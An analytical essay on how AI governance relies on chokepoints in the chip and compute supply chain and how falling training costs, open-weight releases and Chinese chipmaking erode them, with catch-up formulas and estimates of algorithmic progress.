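# The spread of AI capabilities and the loss of governance chokepoints

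## What a chokepoint is and which ones AI has

The most capable AI systems depend on a small number of companies. A few laboratories build them, a few cloud firms own most of the machines they run on, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips in those machines, and one company in the Netherlands builds the equipment that prints the finest circuits on the chips. Most of these firms are under the jurisdiction of the United States or one of its allies. A government that wants to find out who is training a powerful model, or to prevent the training, can do much of this by dealing with a few dozen organisations.

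These chokepoints may not last. Engineers keep getting the same capabilities from less computing power, some developers publish finished models for anyone to download, and China is building its own chip industry. A government can summon the head of a laboratory or refuse a licence to a chip exporter, but it has no comparable control over ten thousand people who each run a downloaded model on rented hardware. How much of their current leverage governments will keep, and for how long, affects when they should act and what they should build first.

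### Seeing, refusing and setting terms

A chokepoint is a stage of production controlled by so few actors that whoever governs them can observe, set conditions on or block what happens at later stages. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such stages arise in the world economy. The hubs of global finance became chokepoints without anyone designing them as weapons. Banks joined the messaging service SWIFT because other banks used it, and as membership grew, much of the world's payment traffic came to depend on one organisation.

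A state with authority over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one watcher can observe everybody. The state may also be able to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

Between watching traffic and refusing it, whoever controls an AI chokepoint can also let it through on conditions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster to an American export rule of November 2026, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Much of what regulators want from AI developers takes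 the same form, such as testing models before release, guarding the weights and reporting accidents. Such conditions have force only while whoever sets them can still refuse those who don't comply.

Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a network, a state needs legal authority over its hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority, as well as a good position in the network. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the authority and the institutions, so they could monitor the network and cut others off from it. On the internet, American agencies could monitor the network, but no domestic institution could order other countries off it. AI hardware looks more like finance, but its hubs lie in several countries. The United States partly gets around this with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods that foreign factories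 make with American technology. Where the rule doesn't reach, it has to rely on persuasion.

Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to have a chokepoint, not just a leading share of the market. The United States meets that standard in AI chips, where the American firm Nvidia has more than 85% of the market. China meets it in rare earths, which chipmaking requires and of which China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, adds that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy originates in China. Each country therefore has leverage over the other. Using that leverage has a drawback even when nobody retaliates, because it can push other countries to develop alternatives. When Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World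 War, Germany responded by working on wireless.

### What it takes to make and run a model

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output by multiplying and adding with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with arbitrary weights. A computer has the network predict the next word of a passage, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The finished weights are stored as a file, and running that file to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference.

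Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference at two operations per weight for every token the model handles. Take a network with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens:

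6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about three thousand years to complete the training run, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. Real training runs take longer because they never reach full speed. Processing a single token with the finished model takes 2 × 10¹² operations, which the same chip could perform in about two thousandths of a second at full speed.

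Training a frontier model takes an industrial-scale computing facility, but running one copy takes very little hardware. Inference still uses a lot of computing in total because popular services have so many users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already used most of the world's AI computing.

Before releasing a model, developers usually follow its initial training with post-training, a further round on worked examples, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers, to improve its skills and behaviour. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training took much less computing than the initial training. Leading developers have since used far more computing for it, but a modest round still takes little. Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore change how it behaves and train away the safeguards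 its developers put in.

### The chain from machine to user

The chain starts with lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce and focus it. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Because the only supplier is in an allied country, governments can restrict access to the machines, and they do so by withholding export licences. The think tank IFP attributes the bottleneck in China's chip output to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and wants those controls extended to an older class of lithography machine.

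Chip factories are the next chokepoint. According to figures Sastry and colleagues collected, TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. A government can require these manufacturers to check their customers. Under American rules, a factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has official approval or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways a factory can show this.

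A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this memory as stacks of chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Governments can require export licenses for it, as they do for processors, and Chinese chipmakers are badly short of it.

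A slightly larger group of companies designs AI chips. Nvidia leads, but Google designs its own processors with Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in one recent quarter, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Buyers have more choice than before, but this matters less to American officials because Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are all American and the same licensing office can reach them. The exception is Huawei, in China. Scarcity adds to the officials' leverage, since a buyer who loses a shipment cannot easily replace it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

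Most finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities shrank. A government can require the owners to identify their customers, report very large computing jobs or turn some customers away.

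Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import certain chips could rent them in a third country. A new American rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-law measure that combines speed with numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to keep remote access in line with existing limits on physical shipment.

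A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months, so the operator can hardly miss it. Some laws attach duties to runs above a set number of operations, but verification is their weak point. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that European and American rules both accepted the developer's own figures without checking them.

Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations developing frontier AI. Like other companies, these developers have addresses and bank accounts, so governments can inspect, license or sue them and test their models.

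While a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it controls them and can withdraw the service from a customer who misuses it. Once the weights are published or stolen, no one controls them. In January 2025, the United States created an export category for the weights of certain models as part of a wider rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the category in the same document that tightened the controls on chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, writes that the infrastructure that gives America its advantage in hardware also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread.

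Users are the last link in the chain, and nobody can count them. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, developers have built more than 200,000 derivative models on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family. Governments ordinarily govern users through laws against the harms they cause. Sastry and colleagues thought this inadequate for the gravest risks, because a single copy of a model can run on so little hardware that the authorities may never find it, and because some harms spread far from where the model is used, as the design for a new pathogen would.

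The number of actors grows from one at the top of the chain to millions at the bottom, where the harm happens. Upstream control is strong but blunt, because nobody can tell from a lithography machine or a crate of processors what someone will eventually do with it.

### Why governments settled on compute

Of everything that goes into a model, computing power, or compute, has attracted the most regulation. Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons.

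Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two people cannot use the same processing time at once. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain, which runs from ASML and TSMC to the cloud companies, is also concentrated.

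Ideas and data have few of these properties. Once a researcher publishes a better training method, readers can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues note that the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are scarcer than algorithms, but officials have no good way to measure talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how they may control it. Sastry and colleagues rated each input and the finished model as follows.

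| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

In the last column, a trained model rates "medium" for excludability and "high" for concentration. These ratings are somewhat doubtful because they hold only while few organisations can produce such a model and its producers keep the weights private. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, has almost no excludability.

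The ratings for compute have limits too, most of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its owner is training there, and someone could build one underground. The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to its capabilities, and a narrow system for biology or weapons may need little compute.

Compute is nonetheless very unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The estimate is based on customs and production records, which may well miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would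 be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the 10% figure leaves out all 660,000, China's true share would be nearer 15%, and the United States would still have almost five times as much compute.

### Three pressures on the chain

More efficient algorithms, the spread of model weights and more diverse hardware each weaken these chokepoints in a different way. When better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, training runs become smaller and harder to detect, and more organisations can afford them. When a developer publishes weights, anyone who obtains them can skip the training run and so avoid the monitoring of large clusters. New chip designers and factories, above all in China, give buyers a source of chips that American licensing does not cover.

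*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes these trends, along with training across scattered machines, as a paradigm shift. Existing policy assumes a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which capable models are expensive, conspicuous and few. In the "Proliferation" paradigm, they are small, easy to hide and easy to modify. Kembery considers this shift probable but not certain, and acknowledges that progress in shrinking models could reach a limit.

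Hardware is the pressure that policy can influence most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total that Chinese firms can use, either at home or by renting abroad. With strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if China's chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows fast. If the United States instead sells China access to American machines, the lead would be 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with fast growth.

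The three pressures do not affect all capabilities equally. A chokepoint can stop giving anyone control over old capabilities while still giving control over new ones. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 50,000 chips this year. Few firms could build it, and governments can reach nearly all of them. If better methods cut the requirement to 500 chips, thousands of organisations could build it, and an order that size would not stand out at any data centre. By then the leading firms will be using 50,000 chips or many more on something the old model could not do, in buildings as easy to spot as before.

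## Why capabilities get cheaper while the leaders stay ahead

In 2017, training a program to recognise the objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost about $5. A fall like that lets small developers afford what only richer ones could before. But the richer ones buy the same chips and read the same papers, so their money goes further too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of both effects.

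### From dollars to performance

A developer who spends i dollars on a training run gets b operations in return:

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h stands for the price-performance of the hardware, meaning how many operations a dollar buys. Training then turns the operations into performance p, which is something measurable such as accuracy on a test:

p = f_a(b)

Here f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Provided the developer has enough data, the two steps combine into a single relation between money and performance:

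p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet score every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years, not far from the actual 200-fold fall.

On a graph of performance against spending, the curve slopes upwards, and a year's progress raises it. A follower can then match last year's best performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A leader who spends the same as last year gets better performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same rise in the curve, so a better chip or training method that works at every scale cannot help followers without also helping leaders. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe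 (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier described the same two effects for methods that reduce the amount of data a model needs.

Some methods, such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), help developers who are behind but do little for whoever owns the strongest model. Epoch AI therefore treats distillation as largely an access effect. By contrast, it expects the main innovations in V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to work at the largest scales too, which would give the leaders a reason to train larger models.

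### How long a follower waits

Suppose that chips and algorithms together make each training dollar g times as productive every year. A capability that cost the leader L dollars then costs L/gᵗ after t years. A follower with a budget of F dollars can afford it after T years:

T = ln(L / F) / ln(g)

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) multiplies yearly gains of 2.8x from algorithms and 1.4x from hardware to get a combined gain of about 4x a year. At that rate, a follower with $10 million can match a capability that cost $1 billion after ln(100) / ln(4), or about 3.3 years. A follower with $100,000 waits twice as long.

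The result depends heavily on g, which researchers dispute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that matching OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the follower with $10 million waits five years. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the leader's budget. At a gain of 4 times a year, a leader who spends ten times as much on a capability delays the follower by only another 1.7 years.

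The leader keeps advancing while the follower waits. The table below shows the effective size of each developer's yearly training run after 3.3 years, including gains from better chips and algorithms, with the follower's first run set to 1. Pilz and colleagues report that large investors have doubled their spending on training about every two years. Gundlach and colleagues assume much faster growth, about 3.6 times a year.

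| | At the start | After 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower, spending $10 million throughout | 1 | 100 |
| Leader, spending $1 billion throughout | 100 | 10,000 |
| Leader, doubling its spending every two years | 100 | about 32,000 |
| Leader, multiplying its spending by 3.6 every year | 100 | about 700,000 |

In every case, the follower reaches the leader's starting level on schedule. If the leader's spending stays constant, the leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the follower. If it grows, the gap widens, and each new capability takes longer to reach the follower than the last. At the fastest rate of growth, the wait lengthens by about eleven months for each year of the leader's progress, so the follower needs roughly two years to match what the leader did in one. That rate could hardly last, since the leader's training run would cost about $70 billion by the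 end of the period.

Epoch AI argues that leaders would keep raising their budgets even as capabilities get cheaper, because better algorithms make a large run more rewarding. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a decade in which algorithms improved quickly. Epoch AI also gives a counterexample: ordinary computing grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. People who already had a good computer or phone had little use for a second. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this saturation if it can replace human labour across much of the economy.

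### Secret methods and shared weights

The leading developers have become secretive about their methods, which this section has so far treated as common to every developer. OpenAI published the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much such secrets matter. It uses data on 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate the effect of training compute on scores in a test of knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date and developer.

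Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Private methods mattered much more among small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Secrecy therefore seems to slow followers trying to reproduce an old capability cheaply, but it explains little of the leaders' advantage. But the compute figures for several closed models are outsiders' estimates, and the sample excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

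Even published methods may help the leaders more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter level. The experiments used tiny networks, so applying the result to frontier models is an extrapolation. If it holds, a small developer's g is lower than a large one's, and catching up takes longer than a single yearly rate implies.

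*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough compute to exploit them. The paper adds that developers short of compute might find methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent now.

The calculation no longer applies once a model's weights are published. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, T fell to zero for everyone with the hardware to run the model. T also falls to zero for anyone who steals a model's weights.

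### Ceilings and contests

The leaders' advantage also depends on extra compute continuing to improve performance. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and after that, extra compute gained the leaders almost nothing. Followers kept benefiting from lower costs and caught up. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader in this position may still keep its customers, for instance by building its model into products that are hard to leave.

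Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect something similar to happen to language models in general. They start from an estimate of how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute C grows:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The error can't fall below 1.7, and each further multiplication of compute reduces it by less. If one developer always spends $1,000 and another starts there but spends 3.6 times as much each year, the gap between their errors widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older estimate of the scaling exponent, the gap widens for about ten years. While it is large, governments have what has been called a "governance window", in which they can aim rules at a few organisations.

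Gundlach and colleagues' own evidence for convergence is mixed. The best scores among models sold at a fixed low price came closer to the overall leaders, but the gap stayed constant or grew for models of a fixed size. The ceiling is also limited in scope because it applies to predicting human text. They acknowledge that a model can learn other skills by practising on tasks or on data it generates, and leading developers now put a great deal of compute into such training.

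Whether the gap closes also depends on what is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that fails if any step fails. If a model fails each step with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. At those odds, a follower's model that gets 99% of steps right can finish a task of about 70 steps, while a leader's model that gets 99.9% right can finish one of about 700. The two models score nearly the same on a test of single steps, but the leader's can do ten times as much work unattended.

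Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, a developer with a constant budget eventually closes the gap with the leaders, provided chips and shared methods keep improving. The gap generally remains on measures without a limit. A programmer who checks short pieces of code will eventually find the cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will keep paying for the best model.

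In a zero-sum contest, a lead stays valuable even when performance is near its ceiling, because a follower can come very close to the leader and still lose. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is no more use against a human, but it still beats weaker programs. Pilz and colleagues see the same pattern in share trading, where the slightly faster trader takes the profit, and in lawsuits, where each side needs only to beat the other.

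### Danger from a level and danger from a lead

Some dangers depend on a model's absolute capability. A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon can do so whether or not a better model exists. As costs fall, more people can train such a model, and eventually almost anyone can. Governments that control the leading developers or the chips can delay this but can't prevent it indefinitely, so they need some other protection by the time the delay ends.

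Other dangers depend on having better AI than one's rivals. A state that wants to overpower a rival's defences, or a company that wants to dominate a market, gains little from the model that was best three years ago. The spread of older capabilities therefore affects these dangers much less, and governance can still focus on the few leading developers. Export controls on chips can preserve a lead while they remain effective.

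Many real threats involve both kinds of task. Fogelson and colleagues say that reproducing a known software flaw needs only a fixed level of skill, but adapting to an active defender may depend on who has the better model. So it matters a great deal whether defenders have access to the leaders' newest systems.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually be the first to discover any kind of dangerous capability. In their example, a large developer reaches a dangerous capability X. By the time a smaller company can train a model with X, the large developer has reached the more dangerous Y. Individuals get X later still. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval between a capability's discovery and its spread a "critical period". They want governments to use this period by requiring large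 developers to test their models and report the results, which they think can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

There are exceptions. A developer may overlook a capability until the public is already using the model. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein shapes, took only about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year, and similar tools might help someone design a pathogen. Even if a leading developer finds that it can't control a model and shelves it, falling costs will eventually let someone less careful build another.

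In *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND emphasises the harm that small models can already do. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given average score on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much text, sound and imagery disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns would require, using past cases to set their scale. One older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer could generate the material for most of these campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have covered even the highest estimates.

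These simulations measure the cost of producing the material, not whether it would deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough for such campaigns, and that developers may tune models to score well on tests. There is some direct evidence, though, including an experiment in which small open models persuaded people on political questions better than a human comparison group did, and about as well as many larger models.

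Puri's findings are compatible with the model of Pilz and colleagues, which predicts that phishing and disinformation would become cheap some years after the leaders could first produce them. They disagree about where governments should direct their effort. Puri also tested whether governments could extend compute controls to smaller users. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system needed more compute than any of the phishing and disinformation campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block that work.

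## How fast followers can catch up

A follower's wait depends on g, the yearly gain in what each training dollar achieves, and most of the uncertainty about g concerns software. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, by a factor that published estimates put anywhere from about 3 to about 60. Under the catch-up formula, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would wait about 4.2 years at the low estimate and about 1.1 years at the high one. A government can pass a law and staff an agency in four years, but would struggle to do so in one.

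### How researchers measure the fall in compute

If a new training method needs a quarter as many operations as an older one to reach the same test score, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Researchers call the yearly gain from all such changes algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. The compute needed for a fixed score halves about every seven and a half months if the gain is 3 times a year, and every two months if it is 60 times a year.

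The ideal experiment would train old and new designs side by side at every size, but large runs cost too much. Researchers instead draw inferences from released models, and for each one they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of ability. Many developers keep their compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long because models soon get nearly everything right.

Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways of working with such limited data. One is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them, though there may be only a handful of these models. The other is to fit an equation that relates ability to compute and date, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how compute affects ability.

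### Where 3 and 60 come from

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits an equation to models released between 2012 and 2023. The equation uses a model's size, the amount of its training data and the year to predict how well it guesses text. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the result was that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study.

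This estimate covers only pre-training, the initial round in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses gains from post-training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, but some had better algorithms and data than others. If those developers also bought the most compute, the equation can attribute gains from better methods to compute, or the reverse. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

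Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader measure of ability. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), and placed models and tests on one scale with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the tests, researchers can use the equation to compare two models that never took the same test.

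Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Only three model families, all of them Meta's Llama models, had enough members trained in the same way to estimate k. The first two give annual gains of 5 and 4 times, but the third gives 20. If more compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement, so a small change in k has a large effect on the estimated gain. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 times a year. They also excluded models known to be distilled. That makes sense for judging a training method, but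 it omits one of the main ways followers catch up.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest figure. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, took compute estimates from Epoch AI and measured ability by an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year, while the median implies 16-fold.

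The lines imply gains ranging from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Leaving out the steepest would lower the weighted average from 57 (which Scher rounds to 60) to about 25. Such extreme results arise when an efficient model follows soon after an inefficient one. For example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

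Epoch AI's review also falls between the extremes, with a best guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included. The 80% interval is 2 to 50, and the review's author warns that the guess might be different on another day. Ignoring any gain from cheaper chips, the catch-up formula gives the following waits for these estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
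|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Best guess from the wider review | 10 times | 2.0 |
| Cheapest models, 2023–2025, median | 16 times | 1.7 |
| Cheapest models, 2023–2025, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 |

### What a pioneer gains and what a follower gains

Much of the variation in the table comes from treating two quantities as one. Pioneers are concerned with how far a better method can push the strongest model beyond existing capabilities on the same compute. For followers, the relevant quantity is how much less compute it now takes to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

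The follower's gain is fairly easy to observe because the old model and its cheaper successor both exist. The pioneer's gain is harder to observe because it depends on a comparison with a model nobody built, such as one trained with GPT-4's methods on ten times the compute. Researchers estimate this gain by training small models and extrapolating.

There are good reasons for the follower's gain to be larger. A follower knows that the level of capability is achievable, may know roughly how the pioneer got there, and can train on the answers of the pioneer's model. It can also tune its own model to the tests researchers use for the comparison, which makes the measured gain larger than the real one.

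Data from Mertens and colleagues' study of developers' secret methods contain both ends of the range. Methods shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or a bit more than 3 times a year. Over much the same period, the least compute a major developer used to train a model that reached a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Over the roughly two years of data, these declines average at least 6-fold and 60-fold a year, respectively.

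The factor of 8,000 comes from the luckiest or most specialised of hundreds of models, at a capability level far below the frontier. It is also a poor measure of the total compute behind the capability. As Epoch AI points out, researchers usually count only the compute used for the small model, even if it learned from a large one that someone else trained.

The follower's rate is still the right one for predicting how soon a demonstrated capability will spread, and the historical figure of 3 is probably too low. Applying 60 to the leaders' own progress would be the opposite mistake, because Mertens and colleagues found that larger training runs alone could account for the whole rise in the best score.

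*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the full range of 3 to 60 times a year for improvement in training methods. It warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about three thousand years. Cutting that to one year would take a little over seven years if methods improved 3 times a year, and about two years if they improved 60 times a year.

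The two-year figure is only a rough estimate, because it depends on a 60-fold annual gain continuing until the total reduction reaches several thousandfold. Scher's trend lines mostly cover less than two years, and many of the gains behind them may not be available to someone with one chip.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues, whose comparison of the transformer with the older LSTM design appeared in the previous section, show that this can mislead, because a better method may save a different fraction of compute in a small experiment than in a billion-dollar training run. They tried to reconstruct the historical gain by removing individual improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

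Most improvements gave less than a factor of 2, and their combined gain was surprisingly small. All the tested changes since the LSTM together saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their individual savings. The 2024 study had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, their measurements account for a 3,360-fold total gain, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study had credited the transformer with only about a fifth of all progress.

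Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to hardware over ten years. At that rate of algorithmic progress, about 1.35 times a year, a hundredfold gap would take about 15 years to close.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all of which use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. Compared with an LSTM, the series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but compared with an ordinary transformer, it is always twice as efficient. A follower who already uses a transformer can't gain again from the switch, so a historical average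 that includes it may overstate the follower's future gains.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of this research to estimate how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. Since 2017, better methods have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, each halving would have taken about 13 months. At that slower pace, closing a hundredfold gap takes about seven years. Forethought, a research group, infers that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than a steady threefold gain each year implies.

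In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort individual inventions in the same way. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps in large training runs but does little, or even harm, in small ones. From published results, they credit the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, with a 20- to 50-fold gain. They credit a compute-independent improvement in how models represent word order with a 1.7-fold gain.

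The researchers also tested several inventions on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two methods that reduce the compute needed for the transformer's attention mechanism lowered the smaller model's training efficiency, one by a third and the other by a half, but left the larger model's roughly unchanged. A combination of three compute-independent methods made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient in the larger. Even the gains from compute-independent methods therefore varied with scale, and they favoured the smaller developer.

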